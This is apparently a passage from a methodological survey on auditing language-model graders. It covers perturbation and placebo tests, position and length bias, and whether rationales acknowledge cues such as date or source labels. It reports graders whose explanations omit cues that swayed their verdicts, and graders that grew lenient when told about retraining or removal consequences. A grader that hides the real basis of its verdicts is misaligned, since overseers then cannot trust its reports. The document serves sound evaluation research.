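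*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) used this method with two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and a list of ten numbered options. A random draw selected an option, and the software added it to the conversation. The model's later reports matched that option in about 99% of cases, and its explanations followed it too. Deference to a mistaken user cannot explain this, because the drawn option really was the model's output.

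In a control condition, Shkolnikov gave the model a secret choice in advance, along with a reason for it, such as the option being even-numbered. When asked later, the model gave that reason. So these models could report a reason already in the text, but that only requires rereading it.

Picking a number from a list is a poor stand-in for grading because there is almost no basis for preferring one number over another. A grader with a 60% chance of choosing A may lean that way because of real features of the answers. If it cites those features to explain a verdict for A, it may be right about why it leans towards A, but the explanation can't show why that run produced A rather than B. In a close call, a long answer's coverage may pull the grader one way while a short answer's brevity pulls it the other. If the grader praises coverage in one run and brevity in the next, both rationales could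 be true, though each omits the feature that favoured the other answer.

### Running the check on one's own grader

Suppose an auditor wants to test a grader that compares pairs of explanations, including the 180-word bread answer and its 110-word version. The auditor first has the grader judge each pair many times, in both orders, giving only a label, to separate pairs with a stable verdict from close calls. Around 200 trials per condition is sensible. Even if the grader never defends a swapped verdict in 200 independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%.

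The auditor doesn't need to edit the verdict in close calls, because the grader's verdict already varies between runs. The auditor takes some runs that ended in each verdict, asks the same neutral question in all of them ("Explain this verdict in two sentences"), and compares the reasons.

For the stable pairs, the auditor changes the label in the grader's earlier turn, so that the grader appears to have chosen the answer it normally rejects. Changing only the label is better than also planting a rationale, because Wang and colleagues found that models are more likely to flag an insertion when its style is mismatched. Some copies of the conversation should keep the true label, to show how the grader explains its real verdicts. Others should credit the changed label to a different grader. If the grader defends the changed verdict equally well whether it is credited to itself or to another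 grader, it can evidently write such explanations without any memory of having judged the pair. In another set of copies, the auditor asks whether the label is the grader's own before asking for reasons.

People or models that don't know which condition a reply came from should then record whether the grader objected, which answer its reasons describe, and which criteria it named. Suppose the grader praises the long bread answer as "thorough" under the true label and the short one as "concise" under the changed label. Its stated criterion has changed with the verdict even though the answers are the same, so the auditor has little basis for treating either word as the reason for the original verdict.

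If the grader instead objects to the changed label because the short answer is less thorough, its stated criterion is at least stable, though a fixed habit of praising thoroughness would produce the same reply. To find out whether the grader actually uses that criterion, the auditor has to vary how thorough the answers are and see whether the verdict changes.

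## Finding what moves the scores by changing the text

To test whether the grader actually uses a feature such as thoroughness or length as a criterion, the auditor takes many answers and writes two versions of each that differ only in that feature. The grader scores both versions, and the auditor averages the differences in score. The result doesn't depend on anything the grader writes about itself.

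The feature needs a precise description. "Length" is too vague, because a writer can lengthen an answer with new facts, examples or repetition, and a grader may treat these differently. "Restates points already made and adds no information" is precise enough for two people to make similar edits. If n is the number of answers, s the score of an original and s′ the score of its edited version, then:

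average effect = (1/n) × [(s′₁ − s₁) + (s′₂ − s₂) + … + (s′ₙ − sₙ)]

If the grader picks the better of two texts, the auditor can have it compare the original and the edited version separately with the same rival answer, then calculate how much more often the edited version wins.

Comparing long and short answers that the grader has already scored is misleading, though less work than rewriting them, because the answers may also differ in other ways. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) shows this for reward models, which are graders trained to output a bare score, often for use in training other models. If the negative film reviews in a dataset also contain more typos, comparing them with the positive ones measures the effect of typos as well as negativity. Sentiment could then appear to have a large effect on a grader's scores even if it had none. When Reber and colleagues compared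 rewritten versions of the same answers, the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller. One reward model built to reduce length bias had also improved less than the simple comparison suggested.

### Separating the feature from noise

A grader that compares two texts may favour whichever comes first, so the auditor runs every comparison in both orders. Suppose a padded answer beats the original 80% of the time when it comes first and 40% when it comes second. The average is 60%, so padding helps a little and position matters more. An auditor who always put the padded answer first would have attributed the 80% win rate to padding alone.

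Grading the same text several times shows how much the score varies when nothing has changed, and averaging the runs removes much of that variation. But a grader can be very consistent and still favour one position. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 graders and measured position bias as the distance between one position's share of wins and one half. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash were the most consistent when rejudging the same items, with reliabilities of 0.992 and 0.988 out of 1, but they also had the largest position biases, at 0.192 and 0.125.

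Ties may have inflated these two figures. In separate runs on the same benchmark, swapping the responses changed Qwen's verdict on 18.9% of items. If every comparison had a winner, that many changes could move a position's share of wins by at most 9.5 percentage points, about half of the reported 0.192. The rate of changed verdicts is easier to interpret and is still high. It was 36.7% on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark.

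Before testing the newest models, Norman and colleagues predicted that three reasoning models would all have position biases below 0.05. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038, while GPT-5.4 had a bias of 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 had 0.094. The researchers had turned off or limited the models' reasoning, so the models might show less bias in normal use. Bias also varied within one family of models, from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models have replaced all of these, and an auditor would have to measure position bias again for each new model.

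The auditor also needs a placebo edit, which changes the wording but not the feature under test. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they instead reworded one sentence, it changed 14.1%. The two rates were statistically indistinguishable, so the gender swap alone doesn't show that the model is sensitive to gender in particular. The model was answering medical questions, not grading, but graders react to irrelevant changes too. Tapwal and colleagues found that labels with no relevant content shifted the verdicts of all five graders they tested.

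A placebo should change about as much text as the real edit. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of text altered by a paraphrase from 5% to 60%, the share of a small model's answers that changed on one medical question rose from 6% to 14%. A placebo is still needed when each text is graded repeatedly. Yang and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier study and found that 14 of 24 effects exceeded the models' ordinary variation between runs, but only 2 of those 14 remained significant when compared with paraphrases.

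That reanalysis used only 100 patient descriptions, so it could have missed small effects. A paraphrase can also change the meaning slightly, which makes the placebo effect larger and a real effect harder to detect. The method does find strong effects, though. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87% of the small model's answers.

Measuring changes in scores or probabilities can reveal effects that are missed by counting changed verdicts. Yang and colleagues had models decide whether short biographies described professors or nurses. Changing the person's gender to female lowered the probability of "professor", but so slightly that almost no answers changed. An auditor who counted only changed answers could have concluded that gender had practically no effect.

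### A worked example

Suppose an auditor pads 200 answers and their mean score rises by 0.6 on a 10-point scale. The auditor paraphrases another 200 answers as a placebo, changing a similar amount of text, and their mean rises by 0.1. The net effect of padding is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 points.

The auditor also needs to know how much chance could have affected this figure. Suppose the paired differences have a standard deviation of 1.4 in each group. The standard error of each mean is 1.4/√200, or about 0.099. The standard error of the difference between the two means is √(0.099² + 0.099²), or about 0.14. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from about 0.23 to 0.77.

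This is good evidence that padding raises scores more than rewording does, but the size of the effect is still uncertain. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 either side would take about 1,500 answers per group. Making both edits to the same answers would usually take fewer answers. The original scores then cancel out, leaving a direct comparison between the padded and paraphrased versions of each answer.

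The average also hides differences between answers. If the paired differences roughly follow a bell curve, about a third of the padded answers scored no higher than their originals. Some of that is noise, but padding may really help some answers and hurt others. The average effect is therefore the right comparison for a self-report about how the grader treats length in general. It is weaker evidence about a rationale for one verdict. Testing that rationale requires repeated tests on the answer in question, as in the bread example.

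### Estimating weights from many verdicts

An alternative is to leave the texts alone, collect many verdicts, and use regression to estimate how much each feature contributes. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, did this for 21 graders and 50,013 pairs of responses. Each grader picked the better response overall. In separate calls, it judged which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, correctness and detail. The researchers then fitted this model to each grader's choices:

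probability of choosing response A = σ(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)

Here each d records which response has more of an attribute, each w is the weight fitted to that attribute, b is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The fitted weights predicted about 82% of the graders' choices. Weights fitted to separate halves of a grader's data agreed closely, with reliabilities from 0.91 to 0.99. The weights differed between graders. Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

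Regression covers many features at once and uses ordinary text, but it has trouble separating the effects of features that occur together. Suppose every extra 100 words in a set of answers comes with exactly one extra detail. A grader that adds a point per detail would give the same scores as one that adds a point per 100 words, and more data of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them. In real data the match is looser, so the estimates depend heavily on the few answers that are long and vague or short and dense. Finding similar weights in both halves of the data doesn't solve the problem, because both halves contain the same correlations. An auditor can solve it by having the grader score a long, vague answer and a short, dense one.

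Cao and colleagues also took their attribute judgments from the graders. A grader that prefers a response for some other reason may also rate it as clearer, and the regression would then give clarity too much weight. The researchers describe the weights as a summary of the grader's behaviour, not its internal computation.

The same problem affects simple correlations. Norman and colleagues measured verbosity bias as the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between the two responses. This correlation was below 0.011 for all 21 graders on MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions. They concluded that verbosity bias has fallen substantially since 2023, but warned against extending this conclusion to other tasks and prompts.

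A grader can be sensitive to length even when length and score have a low correlation, because a penalty for padding and a reward for complete answers can cancel out. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, two of Norman and colleagues' graders, penalised filler but preferred complete responses to truncated ones.

The correlations are also suspiciously small. For 17 of the 21 graders they were below 0.005. With 2,391 comparisons, chance would usually produce a larger correlation even for a grader that ignored length. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for doubt. It found that a predictor that read only surface features, such as length and formatting, could reproduce 67.4% of the human votes on MT-Bench. Graders that mostly agree with those votes would probably favour the same features to some extent. The measure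 may therefore have missed a preference that the graders had.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, took pairs of responses in which people had preferred one, then shortened the preferred response and lengthened the other. These changes overturned between 11.2% and 73.8% of the verdicts that 18 graders had originally got right. Most of these graders are older than Norman and colleagues', which may explain part of the difference between the two studies' results.

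Some verdicts change because of noise, so it helps to count changes in both directions. Across the twelve kinds of edit that Zhou and colleagues tried, 384 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong verdicts became right. Much of this grader's apparent bias may therefore have been general instability. GPT-3.5-Turbo's changes were far more one-sided, with 1,087 correct verdicts becoming wrong and 118 wrong verdicts becoming right.

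Graders can also differ in whether they favour short or long answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on maths problems with concise and verbose solutions. An AllenAI model picked the correct solution over an incorrect one 81.2% of the time when the correct one was concise, but only 56.2% of the time when it was verbose. A model based on DeBERTa, an older and smaller language model, showed the opposite pattern, with 49.5% when the correct solution was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose.

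### When an edit changes more than it should

Auditors often use a language model to write the edited versions, and it may make changes they didn't ask for. Reber and colleagues found that GPT-4o corrected typos when they asked it to change only the sentiment of a review. A higher score after such an edit could come from the corrections.

Reber and colleagues' solution was to rewrite each text twice. To test padding, the auditor has a model pad an answer and then remove the padding from its own version. The auditor compares the two rewrites and leaves the original out, so that both texts contain the model's corrections. They checked the method by adding typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then measuring the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be close to zero. Comparing originals with single rewrites produced a false effect that grew with the number of typos, while comparing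 first and second rewrites did not.

The method assumes that the rewriter makes the same sorts of incidental change in both directions and that these changes don't alter the effect of the feature under test. The first assumption could easily fail for padding, because a model told to remove repetition may also cut some content.

It is hard to pad a text without changing what it claims. Chen and colleagues wanted to use padded sentences as an example of a harmless edit, but their generator added phrases such as "as is well known", which look like filler and yet assert something new. For 67.4% of the 46 edits in the first batch, most annotators thought the edit had changed how much the sentence claimed. An automatic filter for such phrases reduced this to 10.9% in a new batch. The annotators still disagreed about additions that only described something more precisely, and Chen and colleagues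 dropped both of their length edits from the study. If people can't agree on whether padding changed the claim, an auditor can't attribute its effect on the score to length alone.

Zhou and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro remove pairs in which the edit seemed to have changed which response was better. This left 291 of the 500 length pairs. The filtering probably removed many bad edits, but Gemini was itself a model grader, and its own biases could have led it to keep others.

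An edit can also produce text that nobody would normally write. Few real answers make three points and then repeat them in different words, so a grader may be reacting to how odd the repetition is. Cutting material from naturally long answers is a useful second test, though it may remove information. Reber and colleagues point out that adding a feature to texts that lack it can have a different effect from removing it from texts that have it, so the auditor should report the two effects separately.

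The effect may also depend on the rest of the answer. Suppose padding adds one point to correct answers and nothing to incorrect ones. Its average effect is 0.5 in a sample where half the answers are correct and 0.9 in a sample where 90% are, though the grader hasn't changed. The auditor can detect this dependence by writing four versions of each answer, correct and incorrect, with and without padding. Each additional feature that can be present or absent doubles the number of versions, so ten features require 1,024.

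None of this helps with a feature nobody thought to test. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), the features that separated essays most emerged from only one grader's verdicts, so a standard list of known biases could easily miss them.

### Edits that ought to change the verdict

Most perturbation studies look for features that affect the score when they shouldn't. The same method can show whether features that should affect the score actually do, which is just as important for checking a rationale. If a grader praises an answer's "careful claims", making the claims careless should lower the score.

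Chen and colleagues tested this with claims that go beyond their evidence. For example, an edit to "The treatment may reduce pain in adults" can widen its scope by changing "adults" to "patients of all ages", or make the claim more certain by deleting "may". Three human annotators judged whether each edit made the sentence claim more than the evidence allowed, and the researchers kept only edits on which a majority agreed. They also made harmless edits to formatting, style and word order.

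Testing a grader requires both harmless edits and edits that introduce overstatements, because a grader can pass either test alone without judging the text well. It can stay stable under harmless edits by giving every text the same verdict, or catch every overstatement by changing its verdict after any edit. Chen and colleagues collected a score from each grader and set the cut-off for a changed verdict themselves, so that they could compare the graders at similar levels of stability.

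On average, the seven graders kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them after only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The best grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, changed its verdict after 56.1% of the edits that mattered. The graders changed their verdicts more often when an edit widened a claim's scope (38.3%) than when it strengthened the claim's commitment (26.2%), and they did so for only 21.0% of deleted hedges such as "may". They were mostly small, cheap models, so leading models may do better. Some of the missed edits may also have changed the score without moving it past the cut-off.

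*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports similar trouble with larger edits. A small model wrote one response to satisfy a criterion and another to violate it, and a second small model graded both. The verdict changed in the right direction in 37.7% of the 493 pairs, changed in the wrong direction in 17.8%, and stayed the same in the rest. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, but both models are weak by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about better graders.

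A grader that fails such a test may still mention the criterion in its rationales. It could accurately praise a text's careful claims even if that care did not affect the score.

### Tracing an error through the grader

Perturbation treats the grader as a black box, changing the text and observing the score. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) used perturbations to look inside two small open graders, Themis and Prometheus, as they rated news summaries from 1 to 5. They had GPT-4o insert a single error into each summary. The eight kinds of error were wrong prepositions, wrong tenses, spelling mistakes, reordered text, swapped names, changed numbers or dates, mismatched pronouns, and reversed meanings.

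Both graders process text through 32 layers of computation. The researchers ran a grader on the summary with the error but replaced its internal values at one place with values from the error-free run. If this restored the original rating, that place had helped to carry the error's effect. They scored the recovery so that 1 meant full restoration and 0 meant none:

effect = (patched result − result with error) / (result without error − result with error)

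They found that the grader works in two stages. In roughly the first 15 layers, it compares the changed word with other text and passes the result to the last position in the prompt, just before the rating. Later layers turn this result into a rating, which becomes readable at around layer 26 in Themis and layer 25 in Prometheus. Themis's rating varied with the kind of error. It was typically 2 for swapped names and reversed meanings, and 4 for wrong tenses.

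The effect predictably starts at the changed word, since the two summaries differ nowhere else, so the route it takes from there is more informative. For swapped names and changed numbers, the pattern suggested that the graders were retrieving information from elsewhere in the article, as they would if they were checking facts. Training Themis as a grader seems to have adapted an existing route, because Llama 3 8B, the general model from which it was made, already had a similar one. In Llama, the two stages were less distinct and the rating became readable two layers later.

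Vasava and Jiang analysed only pairs in which the error changed the rating. They therefore describe how these graders process such errors, but not why other errors have no effect, a failure that Chen and colleagues found to be common. Under the same prompt, the general Llama model changed its rating for only about 39% of the pairs. Tracing is most useful for finding out how a feature affects the rating after a perturbation has established that it does.

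### Is perturbation the right standard?

Perturbing the text to see whether the score changes is the most direct test of whether a grader uses a criterion, and the grader can't pass it by giving a plausible explanation. This makes it a good standard for checking a rationale or self-report. However, the auditor tests only a particular edit and has to argue that the edit represents the feature.

If a grader denies that length affects its scores, but padding raises them by 0.5 points more than a placebo, the denial could still be true, because the padding may have made the answers seem more thorough. The auditor should therefore also lengthen the answers in several other ways and check that the effect persists. A result near zero needs even more caution, because the sample may have been too small or the effects on different answers may have cancelled out.

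Perturbation is less suited to checking a grader's claims about how much weight it gives each criterion. If padding has a large effect and clarity a small one, the auditor may just have added a lot of padding and made the answers only slightly less clear. Importance also depends on how much a feature varies in practice. Suppose a grader would take five points off any answer that insults the reader, but none of the 10,000 ordinary answers it grades contains an insult. Perturbation would show a large effect, while a regression on those answers could not estimate a weight for insults. A claim by the grader that politeness hardly matters to its scores would be true of the answers it normally grades but false of how it would treat an insult, so the auditor has to specify which of the two the question is about.

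## Do rationales mention the irrelevant cues that changed the verdict?

Padding an answer can also change how thorough it seems, so it's hard to prove that a rationale praising thoroughness is false. An auditor can avoid this problem by leaving the text alone and changing a label beside it, such as the supposed author's age. Researchers call this kind of irrelevant information a cue. If changing the cue changes the verdict, the auditor can check whether the rationale mentions it. The acknowledgement rate is the share of these rationales that mention the cue.

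The method comes from research on models' written reasoning, or chain-of-thought. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin, Michael and colleagues biased models towards particular answers and found that the models' reasoning justified those answers without mentioning the bias. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues put hints into the questions and found that models often followed the hints but rarely mentioned them.

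### Labels swapped between two fixed answers

Marioriyad and colleagues ran this kind of test on six graders. They used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of Reddit explanations for non-experts, and 100 pairs of texts from LitBench, a creative-writing benchmark. They added a one-sentence label for each response below the pair, for example saying that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. They then swapped the labels without moving the responses, so that a steady preference for whichever response came first would cancel out.

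Besides the date, they tested labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education, and for the source (a human, an expert, a language model or unknown). The graders returned a choice and a brief reason, with random sampling turned off.

On the factual answers, the "2025" label shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points, and none of its rationales mentioned the date. Qwen3-235B mentioned the date in 57% of its rationales, but its choices still shifted by 32 points. Gemma 3 27B mentioned it in 46%, and its choices shifted by 37 points.

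The results for creative writing were starker. The table gives the shifts in percentage points and the share of rationales that mentioned each label.

| Grader | Shift towards "2025" | Mentioned the date | Shift towards "educated" | Mentioned education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
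| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Qwen mentioned education in 76% of its rationales for factual answers but in 13% of those for creative writing, where the label shifted its choices by 74 points.

The source labels had smaller effects on most graders. All six favoured creative writing labelled as human over creative writing labelled as a language model's, by 7 to 45 points. At most 2% of any grader's rationales mentioned the source. The graders also favoured writing by supposedly older authors, but no rationale for the creative texts mentioned age.

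Gender labels shifted choices by at most 6 points, in no consistent direction, and no rationale mentioned them. This omission may accurately reflect how little the labels mattered. Ethnicity showed the reverse of the usual pattern. Qwen mentioned it in 46% of its rationales for factual answers and Gemma in 25%, although it shifted Qwen's choices by only 3 points and Gemma's by zero.

*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) had already reported a pilot with source and date labels on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. No rationale in the pilot mentioned a label. Both papers report the same date shifts for GPT-4o, 30 and 16 points, so the later paper probably reuses the earlier results and shouldn't count as a replication for that grader.

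### What the shift and the acknowledgement rate measure

Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift as the share of verdicts that flip when the labels swap, but the figures in their tables are differences between two selection rates. In the pilot, GPT-4o picked the first factual answer 72% of the time when that answer was labeled "2025" and 42% of the time when it was labeled "1950", so the reported shift is 30 points.

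The difference in selection rates is a reasonable measure of bias towards a label, but it gives only a minimum for the number of verdicts that changed, because flips in opposite directions cancel. If every flip went towards the newer label, 30 of the 100 verdicts flipped. The same two rates would also result from 58 flips towards the newer label and 28 towards the older one, or 86 in total. The verdicts that flipped are the ones whose rationales need checking.

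Qwen's small net shift on ethnicity could come from many verdicts flipping in opposite directions and mostly cancelling out. Ethnicity may therefore have affected many of its verdicts, as its frequent mentions of ethnicity suggested.

With only 100 pairs, small shifts may also be due to chance. If ten verdicts flipped one way and four the other, the shift would be 6 points, and a fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. GPT-4o's preference for factual answers labelled "human" over those labelled as a language model's was 6 points. Shifts of 30 or 71 points are far too large to attribute to chance.

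The acknowledgement rate has a similar problem, because it averages over all rationales, not just those for verdicts that flipped. This makes no difference when the rate is zero, as it was for GPT-4o and the date. But Qwen's rate was 57%, or 114 of 200 rationales. If exactly 32 pairs flipped, they account for 64 rationales, and the other pairs account for 136. All 114 mentions could come from those 136, or all 64 rationales for flipped verdicts could mention the date. Qwen's acknowledgement rate for flipped verdicts could therefore be anything from 0% to 100%.

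Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, use a better measure in their study of models that adapt answers to a user's opinions. They leave out questions on which the model took a firm stance without the cue, and then calculate:

rate of stated use = (answers that follow the cue and whose reasoning states a decision to follow it) / (answers that follow the cue)

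The equivalent for a grader would cover only verdicts that flipped towards the label, and would count only rationales that give the label as a reason. A remark such as "although it dates from 1950, this answer is clearer" would not count, because it mentions the label but doesn't present it as a reason for the verdict.

A mention rate of zero doesn't mean that the graders denied using the cue, especially given how Marioriyad and colleagues put the question. They asked for a brief explanation of "why this response is better" and told the graders to consider correctness and clarity. A sensible answer names something in the text, since a label can't make a text clearer.

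The labels may also be relevant. An explanation of genetics from 1950 predates the discovery of DNA's structure, so there is some reason to prefer a newer one when judging correctness. An expert's answer is also more likely to be right. The labels were false, but the grader had no way to detect that. GPT-4o favoured "expert" over "unknown" by 18 points and "human" over "unknown" by 7, roughly as a person who believed the labels might.

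This is a good defence against the charge of bias, but it doesn't justify leaving the date out of the rationale. A grader that treated the date as evidence of accuracy could have stated this in a few words. Its rationale might still be partly right, since the grader may have judged the answer "more accurate", just as a grader may have judged the padded bread answer "thorough". The defence is less convincing for creative writing, where the date is poor evidence of quality and Claude 3 Haiku shifted by 71 points.

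### When the explanation changes and the verdict doesn't

A cue could also alter the reasons that a grader gives without altering its choice. Tapwal and colleagues looked for this by having their five small graders compare 1,000 pairs of summaries under five conditions:

- **Blind:** neither summary has a label.
- **Truth:** the labels credit summary 1 to a language model and summary 2 to an older program that extracts sentences.
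- **Flip:** the same labels, swapped.
- **Placebo:** credible-looking badges that carry no information about quality.
- **Reveal-after:** the grader judges with swapped labels, then sees the correct ones and can revise its verdict.

In most of the experiments, both summaries were paraphrases by the same language model, which kept real differences in quality small. It also meant that even the "truth" labels were usually false.

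To measure changes in the explanations, Tapwal and colleagues took the cases in which a grader gave the same verdict with and without labels. They converted each explanation into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated:

drift = (1 − cosine similarity) / 2

Drift is 0 when two embeddings point in the same direction, 0.5 when they are unrelated and 1 when they point in opposite directions. The reported drift was about 0.75 to 0.81 for every grader. Tapwal and colleagues concluded that the graders substantially rewrote their explanations even when their verdicts stayed the same.

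These values are implausibly high, because they would make two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries less alike than two unrelated texts. They may be the share of explanations that drifted past some threshold, a measure the paper also defines. In the padding test the drift was 0.14 to 0.18, which is more plausible. The explanations probably did change, but it isn't clear by how much, and almost any change to a prompt will alter some of an explanation's wording.

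A second measure scored each explanation 1 if its embedding was closer to a description of the side the label favoured, and 0 if it was closer to a description of the other side. The average was about 0.43 for Mistral 7B, 0.25 to 0.35 for Llama 3.1 8B, and at most 0.10 for the other three graders. These averages are all below 0.5, so the explanations were more often closer to the description of the other side. This is weak evidence that the labels influenced the wording.

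Without labels, Gemma 2 9B chose summary 1 in 540 of 1,000 comparisons. With the "truth" labels, it chose summary 1 every time. If it was following the "language model" label, swapping the labels should have moved its preference to summary 2, but it still chose summary 1 in 800 cases. Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B chose summary 1 every time under both sets of labels. Adding labels affected these graders, but what the labels said mattered much less.

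A rationale that gave "because a language model wrote it" as the reason for preferring a summary would therefore have been wrong about these verdicts, even though it would have counted as acknowledging the cue. An auditor has to find out which property of a cue affects the grader before deciding what an honest rationale would mention.

### Locking the evidence before scoring

Locking the notes before scoring, as Proof-Before-Preference requires, made the graders change their verdicts much less often. In the reveal-after condition, they changed 76–85% of their verdicts under a plain prompt and 5–22% under the procedure. The procedure also reduced the share of explanations with language that matched the change to a summary, from 30–55% to 15–26% when the researchers padded one summary and from 48–67% to 18–26% when they made one sound more confident.

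Asking for more structured reasoning alone did not have this effect. Tapwal and colleagues also tried a prompt that told the graders to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding, without locking any notes. Between 48% and 70% of the explanations then matched the padding, more than under the plain prompt. A list of criteria may give a grader more opportunities to present padding as a strength.

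Much of the improvement came from ties. With Proof-Before-Preference, the graders called between 82% and 94% of the pairs ties, whether or not the summaries had labels. They never called a tie under the plain prompt, although it allowed them to. Ties were usually the right answer, since two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties. But labels would also have no effect on a grader that called every pair a tie, so the procedure needs testing on pairs in which one summary is better and the label favours the other.

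Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, gave graders pairs of answers that reached the same correct conclusion. One answer in each pair had a complete chain of evidence, while the other had citations but left out a step. Under a plain prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always chose the complete answer. When the prompt told them to put correctness first and give no credit for citations as such, GPT-5.5 still chose it 99% of the time, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so only 71.5% of the time and called the rest ties. These ties were mistakes, because the instruction allowed complete support as a tiebreaker.

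Zhao and colleagues had more success removing the cue. They had the grader restate both answers in a fixed format without citations, then compare the restatements. Both models chose the complete answer at least 99% of the time, though this cost five to six times as much as a single comparison. A grader can't be influenced by a cue it never sees, so for cues an auditor already knows about, removal is safer than relying on the rationale to disclose them.

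### Telling the grader what its verdict will do

Some cues concern the consequences of the verdict. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three graders classify 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. In three of the four conditions, they told the grader how its scores would affect the model that wrote the response. Low scores would lead to retraining in one condition and permanent removal in another. In the third, high scores would lead to deployment to millions of users.

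The graders became slightly more lenient, by an average of 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points across two safety benchmarks. The most striking drop was in how often a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 called subtly harmful responses unsafe, from 33.1% normally to 23.3% when good scores would lead to deployment. Gupta and colleagues had predicted that the prospect of deployment would make graders stricter.

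Of the three graders, only DeepSeek-R1 wrote out its reasoning. Gupta and colleagues searched this reasoning for signs that the model had considered the consequences, and reported none in 4,560 judgments. They concluded that reading a grader's reasoning cannot detect this kind of bias.

That conclusion depends on a keyword search, and the count of exactly zero is suspicious. The keywords included "consequence", "production", "permanently" and "shut down". A grader reasoning about thousands of responses, many of them harmful, would surely use some of these words for unrelated reasons, such as discussing the consequences of mixing chemicals. A working search should have flagged these uses, so this one may not have processed the reasoning properly. The detailed results for this grader also add up to 3,460 judgments, not 4,560.

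The cause of the leniency is also uncertain. The normal condition had no extra text, so any added sentence about an important evaluation might have had the same effect. This would explain why threats and rewards moved the graders in the same direction. DeepSeek-R1 also ran with random sampling, and each of its shifts is measured against the same normal run, so an unusually strict normal run would make all three conditions look lenient. If the particular consequences didn't influence the verdicts, accurate reasoning wouldn't need to mention them. Having people check a sample of the reasoning and testing a placebo sentence of similar length would resolve much of this uncertainty.

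### Newer graders

Most of the graders above are several generations old, and newer ones don't react to all the same cues. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five language models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. They counted a bias only if a cue clearly changed more than 5 in 100 verdicts beyond the share that changed when they sent the same prompt twice.

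By this standard, none of the five graders was biased by a claim that most people preferred the worse answer, or by a famous model's name attached to it. The prompt told the graders to ignore the assistants' names, which may have helped. They still reacted to emotional rewriting and to invented citations on the better answer. All five also marked down better answers that the researchers had padded, although the prompt told them to ignore length. These results are about verdicts, so an auditor can use them to choose which cues to look for in current graders' rationales.

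Newer graders' rationales seem to be most accurate about the influence of citations. In another of Zhao and colleagues' tests, two answers had the same content, but only one had citations. GPT-5.5 preferred the cited answer in 85.8% of comparisons on one set of questions, and its rationale mentioned sources or citations every time it did. Claude Sonnet 4.6 preferred the cited answer in 50.9% of comparisons and also mentioned citations every time. Separate tests with other changes to the answers supported these rationales. GPT-5.5 preferred an answer with only the names of sources added in 58.8% of comparisons, but when a similar amount of text without sources was added instead, it preferred the plain answer 99.5% of the time.

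However, GPT-5.5 also mentioned citations in 96.5% of the comparisons that it called ties. Zhao and colleagues distinguish between perceiving a cue and using it, and GPT-5.5's rationales show that it perceived the citations but reveal little about whether it used them. The cited answer won 86.2% of the comparisons in which GPT-5.5 mentioned citations, barely more than the 85.8% it won overall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned citations in only 40.1% of its ties, so a mention in its rationale raises the chance that the cited answer won from about 51% to 72%. An acknowledgement rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the grader mentions the cue when the cue didn't affect the verdict.

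The contrast with GPT-4o, whose rationales didn't mention dates, could mean that newer models are more open. Alternatively, graders may readily mention a cue that sounds like a good reason, and citations do because they make an answer easier to check. Qwen mentioned education far more often for factual answers than for creative writing, which fits this second explanation, but its frequent mentions of ethnicity don't fit. Testing date labels on current models would help to separate the two explanations.

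A longer record of the grader's work can reveal an influence that the final rationale omits. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied graders that can run code and inspect files while checking another model's work. They added a false note that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of a grader's correct verdicts. In one example, the grader confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had been copied correctly, then failed the work anyway.

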